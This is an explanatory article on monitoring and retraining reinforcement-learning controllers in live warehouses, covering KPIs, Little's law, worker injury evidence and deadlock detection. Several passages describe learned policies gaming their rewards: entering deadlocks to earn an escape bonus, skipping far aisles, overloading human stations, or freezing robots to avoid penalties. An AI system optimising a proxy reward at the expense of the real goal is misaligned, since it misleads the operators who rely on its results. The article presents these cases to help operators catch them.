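# Monitoring and retraining reinforcement-learning controllers in live warehouses

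## What a learned warehouse controller does once it is live

A warehouse controller is the software that makes operating decisions on the floor: which robot goes first at a crossing, which shelf a tote (a plastic storage box) returns to, how fast packages flow towards the docks. In most warehouses, engineers write the rules for these decisions by hand. A learned controller instead uses a policy, which maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. A computer finds the policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Most of that trial and error happens in a simulator, before the controller directs any real robots. The warehouse keeps changing after the controller goes live, as customers order different things, racks move and robots wear out. Somebody has to check whether the policy still works, and retrain or replace it when it does not.

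### One decision, worked through

Take a fleet of mobile robots that carry totes between storage and picking stations. Where their paths cross, the controller decides which robot gets priority. Reinforcement learning describes this problem with a state, an action and a reward. The state is the situation at the moment of decision: where each robot is, where it is going, and how long the queue is at each station. The action is the choice of who goes first. The reward is a number that follows each action, in this case completed transports minus a charge for delay:

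$$r_t = c_t - \lambda w_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of transports completed in time step $t$, $w_t$ is the total number of minutes all robots spent waiting in that step, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a minute of waiting counts against a completed transport.

A policy that chased the next reward would do badly, because a quick delivery now can cause a jam later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting a little less:

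$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return the controller gets if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on.

Suppose robots A and B reach a crossing together, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. A's station lies just past the crossing, and A would block the crossing for three minutes while a worker empties its tote. B has further to go, and four more robots are stuck behind it. If A goes first, five robots wait three minutes each, for a penalty of 1.5. If B and its followers go first, A waits one minute, for a penalty of 0.1. A and B both deliver in either case, for a total reward of 2, so (ignoring discounting and the other four deliveries) the first choice is worth 0.5 and the second 1.9. A rule that favours whichever robot is closest to finishing would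 pick A. A good value function accounts for the later waiting, so the policy learns to pick B.

The reward is easy to get wrong. Müller's (2025) doctoral thesis from Magdeburg, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, works through a case with two robots. Each holds a stretch of path, and one has already requested the stretch that the other holds. If the other robot makes the matching request, each waits for the other in a deadlock that neither can break. Müller warns that a policy given a bonus for getting out of deadlocks may learn to enter them to collect the bonus. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that a warehouse is running well, so operators also need key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure the operation itself.

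Teams train the policy in a simulator because it starts out choosing actions more or less at random and performs terribly. The simulator calculates the result of each action and returns the reward, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. This repeats over a great many simulated runs. Müller suggests using a commercial package such as Plant Simulation or AnyLogic, or an environment the team writes itself in Python. The designers also have to choose when the policy acts. Acting at fixed intervals is simpler, but can miss fast or irregular events if the intervals are too long. The policy can instead act whenever an event calls for a decision, such as a robot finishing its task.

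Engineers normally freeze the policy once training ends. The live controller applies what it learned and learns nothing further until someone retrains it, so any mistake in the simulator, such as a robot that turns faster than the real one, carries over into the warehouse.

### The decisions that learned controllers take

Priority at crossings is one of several decisions that researchers have handed to reinforcement learning. Four come up repeatedly:

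- Dispatching, or which robot takes which transport. Bhattathiri, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation Analysis of a Reinforcement-Learning-Based Warehouse Dispatching Method*, studied a simulated dispatcher that takes account of both travel distance and due date.
- Routing priority, the example above, which Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, tested in simulation.
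- Storage location, or where a tote or rack goes after use. *E-commerce warehousing* (2021) treats this as a policy to learn in simulation, and Teck, Phạm and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning for the real-time inventory rack storage assignment*, combine it with the question of when to refill the racks.
- Release rate, or how fast work enters the next part of the building, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) approaches through recorded data from Amazon's package flow.

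These decisions differ in how quickly a mistake shows. A bad priority choice causes a queue within minutes. A bad storage choice may have no effect until a customer next orders the product, perhaps days later, and by then the controller has made thousands of other choices. Mistakes in the release rate take an intermediate time to show, because the packages let through cause trouble only when they reach a full conveyor downstream.

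The decisions also interfere with one another. A dispatcher that sends six robots to one aisle makes it harder to set priorities there, however good the priority policy is. *Omni-scale Learning-based Sequential Decision Framework for Order Fulfillment of Tote-handling Robotic Systems* (2026) therefore treats order fulfilment as a chain of linked decisions. Its test cases are synthetic but imitate the size of real sites, where a large installation typically has 50,000 to 75,000 storage locations. Because the decisions interact, a fall in throughput (orders, packages or transports completed per unit of time) does not by itself show which policy caused it.

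### Where the controller sits

Several layers of software already run an automated warehouse. The top layer, the warehouse management system, tracks goods from arrival to departure. According to *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024), in industry this system also schedules orders, and it issues a work order only when there is enough stock to fill it. Below it, the fleet manager assigns transport jobs to mobile robots and coordinates their movement. A path planner then computes routes timed so that no two robots occupy the same place at once.

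A learned controller can take over a single decision within this stack and leave the rest unchanged. A release-rate policy belongs near the warehouse management system, and a dispatching policy belongs inside the fleet manager. A priority policy sits just above the planner and ranks the robots. The planner routes the first robot, treats that route as a moving obstacle for the second, and continues down the ranking.

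This arrangement limits the damage a poor policy can do, because the planner still rejects any route that would end in a collision, whatever planning order it receives. Jams are still possible, though. Zheng and colleagues note that planning robots one after another is not guaranteed to find a route for every robot, even where a different order would have worked.

Other designs give the policy more to do. In Müller's experiments, the policy chooses each robot's moves, so it must also learn to avoid collisions. A patent document, *System and Method for Real-Time Order Projection and Release*, describes a more cautious design, in which a learned component only sends the main controller a recommendation about releasing orders, and a separate training module retrains that component on operational data. The patent is not evidence that anyone runs this design. A policy that controls more of the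 stack needs more monitoring, because other layers can catch fewer of its errors.

People's safety should depend on certified safety functions, not on any of these layers. One example is a scanner on the robot that cuts the drive when a person comes too close. These functions work separately from the fleet software, and a learned controller should have no means of overriding them. To the controller, a safety stop is just a robot that has halted unexpectedly. Safety stops still matter for monitoring because transports slow down if people start walking through an aisle that used to be empty, even though the policy has not changed.

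### Müller's procedure model

Most research on warehouse reinforcement learning ends when the trained policy outperforms other methods in a simulator. Müller's thesis also sets out what should happen next, in a procedure model that he and his colleagues first published in 2023 as *A Framework for Applying Reinforcement Learning to Deadlock Handling in Intralogistics*. (Intralogistics is the movement of goods within a site.) The model has four stages. Planners first formulate the problem, which includes choosing the state, action and reward. They then select a model of the warehouse to train in. In the third stage, they select an algorithm, then tune, train and evaluate it repeatedly until the results are good enough. The fourth stage, deployment, has three steps.

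Engineers first connect the policy to the site's existing hardware and software, and it begins to make decisions in real time. It then has to handle conditions that the simulator may have left out, such as late data and delays between a command and the robot's response. How often commands are updated can also matter. Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, moved a policy from simulation to physical robots, with the robots' arms switched off, and examined how sensitive it was to this frequency. That was a factory-type trial, not a live warehouse, but a warehouse policy also has to move from simulation to physical robots.

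The second step is monitoring. Müller names three KPIs to track: throughput, lead time (the time from the release of an order or transport to its completion) and the frequency of deadlocks. Operators should also watch for anomalies, meaning unexpected behaviour that may indicate a fault in the policy's decisions or in its connection to the rest of the system. The two kinds of check complement each other because KPIs can stay normal for a while even when the policy makes strange choices, particularly on a quiet day with spare capacity.

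The third step is continual learning, a term that generally covers any updating of a policy during operation without a planned end to learning. Müller describes retraining the policy periodically, rather than after every decision, on fresh data from the warehouse so that it can adapt to new demand patterns, new kinds of deadlock or changes to the site. The engineers may also have to revise the simulator, since a policy retrained in an outdated model of the warehouse will learn to handle conditions that no longer hold.

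All of this is a proposal. The thesis's experiments compare learned policies with rule-based methods in grid-shaped test environments and external simulation software. The learned policies did better in complex, congested layouts. The rules remained competitive where robots had room to move, and they needed less computing power. Those results bear on the first three stages, but the thesis does not test the fourth in a live warehouse. Its description of that stage also omits much that an operator would need to know. It does not specify the level at which a falling KPI should raise an alarm or how often to retrain, and it does not include a trial that a retrained policy must pass before it replaces the old one.

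### What is known of live use

Amazon's DeepFleet is the best-documented learned model of a working warehouse fleet. It is a set of four neural networks that predict how robots will move, not a reinforcement-learning controller. The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes training them on production records of robot positions, goals and interactions from hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon's warehouses. Given the recent state of a floor, the networks forecast what the robots will do next, such as move forward, turn or wait.

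In the published test, Amazon's researchers held back seven days of records from seven warehouse floors, had each of four networks predict 60 seconds ahead, and compared the forecasts with what the robots had done. One measure was the share of time that robots lose to congestion. The best network on this measure, trained on about 5 million robot-hours, came within 3.4% of the true figure. The worst, which treats the floor as an image, missed by 187%. No network chose actions to earn a reward in this test. The paper mentions reinforcement learning only as one of several ways engineers might later adapt such a model.

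Amazon credits DeepFleet with a 10% gain, but its accounts of that gain do not quite match. In its announcement, Amazon wrote that the model "will improve" the fleet's travel efficiency by 10%. In a later post for technical readers, it wrote that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, making its robot deployments 10% more efficient. But the same post ends by explaining that the team is using the models to predict congestion at first, and that task assignment is a longer-term goal. Neither account gives a baseline, a number of sites or a measurement period. The 10% is best read as Amazon's estimate of the benefit of good traffic forecasts, and it is not evidence of how well a reinforcement-learning policy performs over months of operation.

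The nearest thing to a commercial reinforcement-learning fleet controller is DeepNav, from the warehouse software company GreyOrange and Google Cloud. Automated Warehouse's *GreyMatter DeepNav the product of GreyOrange, Google Cloud collaboration* lists navigation and task assignment by reinforcement learning among its features, and reports a planned release in early 2026. GreyOrange's chief executive, Akash Gupta, told the magazine that nobody had attempted this at commercial scale before and that "it was only in research papers." He also promised that "every single day, every site will perform better", a claim that monitoring should check. A company release, RoboticsTomorrow's *GreyOrange Recognized as a Representative Provider in Gartner® Innovation Insight*, still described DeepNav as in development, and it is unclear whether it has since gone live at a customer's site. GreyOrange's existing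 platform runs at more than 100 sites. The company said in Robotics 24/7's *How GreyOrange GreyMatter makes warehouse orchestration intelligent* that this platform learns over time, but this could mean many methods other than reinforcement learning.

None of the other cases is a confirmed example of reinforcement learning directing a robot fleet in a live warehouse. Ocado Group's *Our technology* lists deep reinforcement learning among the techniques behind the online grocery company's robotic picking and packing, but that involves controlling an arm rather than directing a fleet. Ocado Group (2026) refers only to "AI orchestration software" for the more than 17,000 robots that fetch products in its warehouses. Payne (2025), in *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*, reported that the robotics firm AgiBot has put reinforcement learning on a pilot production line, where robots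 pick up new skills within tens of minutes, and that the firm calls this the first real-world use of the method in industrial robotics. But that is manufacturing, and it also concerns the skills of individual robots. MIT's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes the priority-setting system from MIT and the automation company Symbotic as "still far away from real-world deployment".

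A limited search found no documented case of a reinforcement-learning controller running dispatching, traffic, storage or release in a live warehouse. Some may well exist, since operators have commercial reasons to keep quiet about what runs their sites, and vendors tend to write "AI" without naming the method. Nobody appears to have published a record of one such policy over a year of real operation, including its failures and retrainings, which would be the most useful evidence here.

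### The operating loop

Running a learned controller is a repeating cycle. Operators measure how the warehouse performs and watch for worsening performance or odd decisions. When they find either, they diagnose the cause, which may be a fault outside the policy, such as a broken conveyor. If the policy is at fault, engineers retrain it, test the new version against the old one and release it, ready to roll back if it performs poorly.

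## Measuring throughput, lead time and side effects

The operating loop begins with measurement. Two careful operators can get quite different throughput and lead-time figures from the same shift, depending on which events they count and over what period.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Throughput is the number of completions in a time window divided by the length of the window. If $C(t)$ is the total number of orders completed up to time $t$, the throughput over a window of length $\Delta$ is

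$$X = \frac{C(t+\Delta) - C(t)}{\Delta}$$

Measuring throughput requires deciding which event counts as a completion. For a robot transport, the obvious event is the robot setting the tote down at its destination. A customer's order could count as complete when a worker picks the last item, when a packer seals the box, or when a scanner at the dock registers the parcel. A site could pick 1,200 orders in an hour and ship only 1,100, with the other 100 waiting to be packed. A dispatching policy has little influence over packing, so picking is the fairer test of it. But the operator should also keep one figure measured at the dock, because a policy can look good on picking while sending packers more orders than they can handle.

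A one-hour window is a reasonable compromise for measuring throughput at a busy site. Over five minutes, throughput varies with every batch of totes, and a whole-day average hides a bad jam at noon.

An order's lead time runs from its release, when the software makes it available to the floor, to its completion. A controller that sets the release rate can therefore shorten the measured lead time by holding orders back, even though the customer waits just as long. A site with such a controller should also time orders from their arrival in the warehouse management system.

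An hourly mean lead time calculated from completed orders leaves out orders that are stuck. A blocked aisle can even lower this mean, because only the easy orders from other aisles are completed. The age of the oldest open order (one released but not finished) is a simple check for this problem.

Operators also need the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of orders finish, because a good mean can include a few very slow orders. For example, if controller A completes 100 orders in 30 minutes each, while controller B completes 94 in 20 minutes each and the other six in three hours each, B has the slightly better mean, at 29.6 minutes. But B's 95th percentile is 180 minutes against A's 30, and its six slow orders have probably missed their lorry. Late totes delay a larger share of orders when each order needs several totes. If each tote independently has a 5% chance of being late, an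 order that needs four totes has an 18.5% chance of waiting for at least one late tote.

### Little's law

A simple equation connects throughput, lead time and the number of open orders. The operations researcher John Little proved it in 1961:

$$N = X \times T$$

Here $N$ is the average number of open orders, $X$ is throughput and $T$ is the average lead time. The law holds for long-run averages in any stable system, whatever sequence the site processes its orders in. With 600 open orders and 1,200 completed an hour, the average lead time is 600 / 1,200 = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes.

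Now suppose the robots start getting in each other's way, and capacity falls to 1,100 orders an hour while 1,200 still arrive. The backlog grows by 100 an hour, so after three hours 900 orders are open. If the site serves orders in sequence and capacity stays at 1,100, an order arriving then will wait 900 / 1,100 = 0.82 hours, or about 49 minutes. An 8% loss of throughput has made the wait 64% longer, and the wait keeps growing for as long as the shortfall lasts.

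A site with a growing backlog is not stable, so the 49 minutes is a forecast for the newest order. The order leaving the building at that moment arrived 45 minutes earlier, when 825 orders were open, so a dashboard of completed orders would show 45 minutes. While a backlog is growing, the lead time of completed orders always lags in this way, but the count of open orders is up to date.

During recovery, throughput can also mislead an operator who looks at nothing else. If engineers restore capacity to 1,200 orders an hour after the third hour, throughput returns to normal at once, but 900 orders are still open. The wait settles at 45 minutes and stays there until capacity exceeds arrivals for long enough to clear the extra 300 orders.

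### Allowing for demand

On a quiet day, throughput measures demand rather than capacity. If 700 orders an hour arrive, a controller that can handle 1,200 completes 700, and so does one whose capacity has fallen from 1,200 to 800. The loss of a third of capacity won't show in the throughput figures until the next busy season. High demand can also mislead, as when a new policy gets credit for a record week that was due to a sale.

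One remedy is to group hours by the number of orders that arrived and compare the old and new policies only within each group. The orders should also be of a similar kind, since an order for six products from distant aisles takes more work than an order for one product nearby. Matching hours by the number of open orders as well can hide the harm done by a poor policy. Such a policy creates a backlog, and comparing only hours with the same backlog treats the backlog as part of the day's conditions rather than a result of the policy.

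Tracking the backlog directly is simpler. If arrivals exceed completions for several hours, the site is short of capacity, though the cause may be absent staff rather than the controller. Throughput also becomes informative in those hours, because it measures capacity when work is always waiting, so an operator can report throughput only for saturated hours.

The most thorough way to account for changes in demand is to save each day's orders and run them through a simulator twice, once with the live policy and once with a fixed reference controller, such as the hand-written rules that the policy replaced. If the policy's mean lead time was 80% of the reference's in March and is 95% of it in June, the policy has lost most of its advantage on the kind of orders that now arrive, however busy June was. Both runs should be simulated, because comparing the policy's live results with the reference's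 simulated ones would mix the policy's quality with the simulator's errors. This method can't detect a problem that the simulator doesn't represent, such as worn wheels, although a growing gap between the policy's live and simulated results would hint at one.

### When the reward and the KPIs diverge

A policy can raise its reward without helping the warehouse, as with the bonus for escaping deadlocks. Plotting the reward, which the training software already calculates for every action, is therefore not a substitute for the measurements above.

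A dispatcher might earn one point for each completed transport. In six minutes, a robot can make two short trips or one long one, so as long as short jobs keep arriving, the policy earns more by never sending robots to the far aisles. The reward rises, and so does throughput if the operator counts transports, but orders that need a tote from the far end wait for hours. The mean lead time of completed orders may even improve. The operator can see the problem only in the 95th percentile of lead time or the age of the oldest open order.

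Sengupta, Liu and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon found a much larger divergence in a simulated warehouse (*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation*, 2026). They studied consolidation, which means moving items from partly filled totes into others so that the emptied totes can take new stock. In the simulation, people can handle any item, but robots can handle only some. For each tote, the policy decides whether to use it, whether to empty or fill it, and whether to send it to a person or a robot.

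When the researchers rewarded the policy only for the number of totes emptied per hour, it reached 61.81, compared with 9.19 for random choices. A site with those stations could not plan on that rate, because the policy also exceeded the limit on queues at the human stations by 563 on the paper's scale, while the robot stations had plenty of room. The policy probably favored the human stations because the simulated robots become less likely to empty a tote the more items it holds, so it could earn reward more easily by sending work to people.

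The researchers then built the limits into training. The policy now had to maximise

$$E(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i \, (\alpha_i - f_i(\pi))$$

where $E(\pi)$ is the number of totes emptied per hour under policy $\pi$, $f_i(\pi)$ is a quantity such as the queue at the human stations, and $\alpha_i$ is the limit on it. Each weight $\lambda_i$ does the same job as the $\lambda$ in the crossing example, but nobody has to guess its value. After each round of training, an algorithm raises the weight on any limit that the policy broke and lowers the weight where there was room to spare. One resulting policy met all four limits and emptied 20.52 totes an hour, a third of the unconstrained figure but more than twice the random one.

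Sengupta and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers only the average over all the policies that training produces, so a mixture can satisfy a limit on average even though individual policies in it break that limit. In practice, they regularly found single policies that met every limit at once. A weekly average at a live site can hide a similar problem. The queue at a picking station may be acceptable on average over the week but far too long every afternoon.

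### Side measures

Limits in the reward help only with the harms that somebody thought to list. An operator therefore needs some measures that play no part in training:

- Late orders, as a share of all orders due. The count has to include orders that are past their deadline and still open.
- Robot distance per completed transport, with loaded and empty travel kept apart. A policy can avoid jams by sending robots the long way round, which wears out wheels and motors. Müller reports distance and waiting time per transport next to hourly throughput for a simulated warehouse, which makes this kind of trade visible.
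- Energy per completed transport, along with the time robots spend at chargers. A policy that keeps every robot working through the morning may leave too few with charge in the afternoon.
- Manual interventions per 1,000 transports, such as a worker resetting a robot, moving it by hand or finishing its job. Deadlocks that staff clear by hand are one kind of intervention, but they need a separate count.

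Manual interventions deserve particular attention because people can keep throughput up while the automation gets worse. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks products from the high and low compartments of mobile shelves, is an example from live warehouses, although it is not a fleet controller. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the arm succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) between January and March 2025. For about 19.4% of requests, however, the software could not plan a way to take the product and passed the job to a person without an attempt. If all the remaining requests led to attempts, the arm completed only about 73% of requests. Each handover can also require an extra trip for the shelf, which adds to robot distance and congestion elsewhere.

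When failures are rare, the failure rate is more informative than the success rate. Robin, an Amazon arm that sorts packages, gripped them successfully 93.73% of the time with a learned model and 92.28% with the best conventional method, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). The success rates differ by only 1.45 percentage points, but the failure rate fell by nearly a fifth, from 7.72% to 6.27%, or about 16,500 fewer failures over more than a million picks.

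### Workers' pace and injuries

In a warehouse where robots bring goods to people, the controller influences how soon the next tote arrives and so how fast people work. Brad Greenwood, who studies warehouse automation at George Mason University, said in an interview that "the robot has the ability to dictate the pace of work" (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News*). No published injury study isolates the effect of a reinforcement-learning controller. The available research compares warehouses with and without robots, and nearly all of it was done at Amazon.

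*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) is the most careful of these studies. It uses yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020, and classes an injury as severe if the worker misses days of work. Robotics was associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones. With those percentages, total injuries rise at any site that starts with more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

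Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to a faster pace. Their best evidence comes from peak periods such as Prime Day, when sprains and strains at robotic sites rose relative both to those at other sites and to cuts, fractures and bruises. A general difference between the two kinds of site would not easily explain that pattern. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported expected pick rates two to three times as high as elsewhere. The study is still observational, and Amazon did not choose at random which sites got robots.

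Earlier reports seem to contradict the finding on severe injuries. Reveal, an investigative news organisation, analysed internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) notes that this is only a correlation. It also includes Amazon's response that Reveal had misclassified injuries as serious and that the company's generous recovery time inflated the numbers. According to the labour-law blog OnLabor, the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, reported 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at other Amazon sites.

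Much of the contradiction probably comes from different definitions. The Center counts an injury as serious if the worker misses days or moves to light duty, whereas Burtch and colleagues count light-duty cases as non-severe. If robots mainly add strains that put people on light duty, "serious" injuries can rise while "severe" injuries fall. An operator who tracks only lost days would see an improvement.

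Amazon disputes that robots or pace make its warehouses more dangerous. It states that in 2022 both its recordable injury rate (injuries that need more than basic first aid) and its lost-time rate were lower at robotic sites than at others. Like Reveal's, this comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between sites. It also covers a later year than the academic study, so conditions may have improved in between. Across all its operations, Amazon reports that the recordable rate fell by 43% and the lost-time rate by 70% over the six years to 2025. Those totals mix robotic and conventional sites, so they don't isolate the effect of robots. In the same post, Amazon notes that strains and similar injuries still make up more than half of all recordable cases.

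Some evidence on pace also comes from Project Soteria, an internal study by an Amazon team in 2020. It examined two temporary pandemic policies: extra time off, and a pause in discipline for workers who missed speed targets. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that the team found lower injury risk under both policies and asked to make them permanent, but company leaders refused, citing productivity. The documents became public through *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff. Amazon replied that Soteria's method was flawed and that it had never used the paper. It argued that injury rates had fallen while deliveries got faster, and attributed the faster deliveries to moving stock closer to customers. It also cited a Washington state judge, who ruled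 after six weeks of testimony that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. But faster delivery through a better network is weak evidence about the pace at one picking station, and the judge ruled only on what the regulators had proved. A link between pace and strain injuries seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

Injuries accumulate too slowly to warn of a bad policy update. At 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers a year, a site with 1,000 workers has six or seven a month. A policy that raised the risk by a fifth would add about one a month, well within normal monthly variation. The operator can detect changes in pace within a day by recording totes per worker per hour, the time between totes, and the longest stretch without a pause. Reports of pain and visits to first aid come sooner than recordable injuries and are more numerous. The site can also set a maximum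 pace at each station and enforce it outside the policy, so that optimizing for throughput cannot push the pace above it.

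## Detecting and counting deadlocks

A group of robots can stand still for several reasons, so an operator who wants to count deadlocks has to define them first. The standard definition comes from computing, where programs that compete for disks and files can block one another. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that together produce a deadlock. For robots that compete for path segments (stretches of floor with room for one robot each), the conditions are:

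- Mutual exclusion: only one robot can occupy a segment at a time.
- Hold and wait: a robot keeps its segment while it waits for the next one. It has little choice, since it has to stand somewhere.
- No preemption: nothing removes a robot from its segment before it moves on by itself.
- Circular wait: in a closed chain of robots, each needs the segment that the next one occupies.

A deadlock requires four conditions: mutual exclusion, hold and wait, no preemption, and circular wait. The first three hold almost all the time in robot traffic, so a detector only has to look for circular wait, where each robot in a loop is waiting for the next one to move. Recovery works by breaking the no-preemption condition, as when the fleet manager orders one robot to back out.

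Three other problems look similar on a dashboard but need different remedies:

| Situation | Do the robots move? | Where the chain of waits ends | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | No | Nowhere, because it closes on itself | Moving a robot out of the cycle |
| Congestion | Slowly, or in turns | At a robot that can move | Time, or less traffic |
| Broken robot | No | At the broken robot | Repairing it or pushing it aside |
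| Livelock | Yes | Often there is no lasting wait | Changing the rule by which robots give way |

Livelock is the hardest of these to spot, because every robot looks busy. Müller gives the example of two storage machines that head for the same shelf, detect each other and both retreat. If they repeat this indefinitely, neither reaches the shelf.

### Finding the cycle

The fleet manager usually has the data needed to detect deadlocks, because it tracks which robot occupies each segment and which segment each robot needs next. VDA 5050, a German industry standard for communication between mobile robots and their control software, assigns the detection and resolution of deadlocks to the central software. Under version 2.1 of the standard (VDA, 2024), each robot reports its status at regular intervals or whenever the status changes.

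Suppose segments 1, 2 and 3 form a small loop. Robot A stands on segment 1 and needs 2, B stands on 2 and needs 3, and C stands on 3 and needs 1. Robot D waits on a side track and also needs segment 1. Detecting this deadlock takes four steps.

1. Build a graph of who waits for whom. The software draws an arrow from each waiting robot to the robot on the segment it needs. This gives A→B, B→C, C→A and D→A.
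2. Search for a cycle. Starting from D, the arrows lead to A, B, C and back to A. The cycle therefore consists of A, B and C. D waits for a robot in the cycle, but nobody waits for D.
3. Confirm that the cycle persists. The software checks again after, say, ten seconds, and counts a deadlock only if the same robots still occupy and need the same segments. VDA 5050 sends status messages on a best-effort basis, so some get lost, and B may already have left segment 2. The planner may also have found B another route in the meantime.
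4. Log it. A useful entry includes the time the cycle closed, the robots and segments involved, the policy version, and how and when the deadlock ended.

The log should list D separately from A, B and C. Moving D frees none of the others, whereas sending B down a side aisle lets A move up, then C, then D. Conventions differ on whether D is deadlocked. A detection routine that Coffman and colleagues describe would include it, because D cannot proceed either. For this one deadlock, then, one site might report three deadlocked robots and another four.

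*Deadlock resolution with deep reinforcement learning* points out that clearing a deadlock can also cause another. If B's side aisle is occupied, the site may have two cycles within a minute. The operator needs a fixed rule for counting them, such as treating a new cycle as part of the old deadlock if the two share a robot and the new cycle starts within a minute of the old deadlock's end.

A cycle proves a deadlock only if each robot needs one particular segment. Suppose robot E will accept either of two charging bays. The robot in the first bay cannot leave until E moves, which makes a cycle, but the robot in the second bay is about to leave. E can then take the second bay, and the cycle disappears. The routine from Coffman and colleagues also covers this case. It assumes that every robot able to proceed does so and gives up its place, then checks whether this lets others proceed, and repeats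 until no more can. Any remaining robots are deadlocked.

### Comparison with a time-out

A simpler detector raises an alarm when a robot has stood still for too long, perhaps two minutes. In the example, it would raise four separate alarms and would not show that moving D is useless. It would also raise a false alarm for a robot that waits three minutes while a worker empties its tote. A longer limit reduces false alarms but leaves real deadlocks in place for longer. The detector also misses livelock, because the robots keep moving.

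The graph search misses broken robots, livelock, and any wait that the fleet manager does not record. For example, a robot may be unable to drop its tote because a picking station is full, while the worker cannot clear the station without a tote carried by a robot stuck in the queue behind the first. This cycle includes the station, so a graph of only robots will not show it. Adding stations and conveyors to the graph solves this problem.

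Running both detectors makes sense. If a time-out alarm goes off and the graph contains no cycle, the likely causes are a broken robot, a slow station or missing data. A second timer can catch livelock by going off when a robot has come no closer to its destination for several minutes.

### Rate and cost

A busy week gives robots more chances to block each other than a quiet one, so the operator should divide the number of deadlocks by the number of transports:

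$$R = 1000 \times \frac{n_d}{n_t}$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of deadlocks, $n_t$ is the number of completed transports, and $R$ is the number of deadlocks per 1,000 transports. The time lost to a deadlock is the number of robots it blocks multiplied by the minutes each one loses. If robots join at different times, the operator adds up each robot's lost minutes. In the example, if A, B and C are stuck for six minutes and D arrives two minutes in, the total is 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 robot-minutes.

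Rate and cost can move in opposite directions. Suppose a site completes 20,000 transports a week. In one week it has 40 deadlocks, each of which stops three robots for half a minute, so the rate is 2 and the total cost is 60 robot-minutes. The next week it has only two, but each stops twelve robots for 20 minutes. The rate falls to 0.1, and the cost rises to 480 robot-minutes. (With counts as low as two, chance also plays a large part, so a change in the rate needs a statistical test.)

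Dividing the number of deadlocks by the number of transports does not remove the effect of crowding. *Towards Deadlock Handling with Machine Learning in a Simulation-Based Learning Environment* (Müller, Reggelin and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which a learned controller for an airport baggage system reduced deadlocks but did not eliminate them. The deadlocks became more frequent as baggage volume rose. A fair comparison of two policies therefore needs similar traffic and the same number of robots.

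### Why a low count can be bad news

The easiest way to avoid deadlocks is to keep robots still. The same 2022 paper describes a neural network that learned to drive three vehicles in a simulated factory with single-lane tracks. It earned 100 points for a delivery and lost 25 for a collision and 1 for each path segment travelled. Early in training, the network could not deliver anything, so moving only lost points, and it first learned to keep the vehicles still. Collisions fell sharply, but no goods arrived. The vehicles began to navigate the factory only after about 150 training runs of 2,000 steps each.

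A milder form of this caution can remain after training. Müller (2023) reports in *Solving Deadlock Situations in Intralogistics with Reinforcement Learning* that learned policies had difficulty keeping throughput high in simulation because they were "excessively cautious" about possible deadlocks and collisions. Such a policy might hold robots outside an aisle until it is empty, even when two could pass through safely.

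Suppose a retrained policy cuts deadlocks from four to one per 1,000 transports, and each deadlock wastes 15 robot-minutes. The policy saves 45 robot-minutes on deadlocks, but if it also makes robots wait six seconds longer on each transport, it loses 100 robot-minutes over the same 1,000 transports. The deadlock count is therefore best read alongside throughput and the average waiting time per transport, including waits that never turn into a deadlock.

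### Prevention, avoidance and recovery in simulation

Hand-written rules involve the same trade-off. Müller, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Deadlock Handling Strategies for Different Warehouse Layouts with an AGVS*, simulated a warehouse with three to nine automated vehicles and compared three strategies:

- Prevention rules out deadlocks by design, with one-way aisles or a limit of one vehicle per aisle.
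- Avoidance allows two-way aisles, but a vehicle must reserve its direction of travel along the route before it sets off.
- Recovery lets conflicts arise, then sends one of the vehicles another way.

The first series of experiments covered 252 configurations, which combined the strategies with six layouts, three aisle lengths and different fleet sizes. The researchers ran each configuration ten times for eight simulated hours. None of the strategies used a learned policy, and the researchers had no real site to check their model against.

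No strategy was best everywhere, but prevention generally had the lowest throughput. In a layout with one-way aisles, it completed fewer transports than avoidance except where both had reached the maximum. In a layout with dead-end aisles and a single-lane connecting route, adding vehicles beyond about five to seven significantly reduced throughput under prevention, mainly because each transport waited longer. The deadlock count at such a site would stay at zero, so an operator who watched only that count would miss the slowdown.

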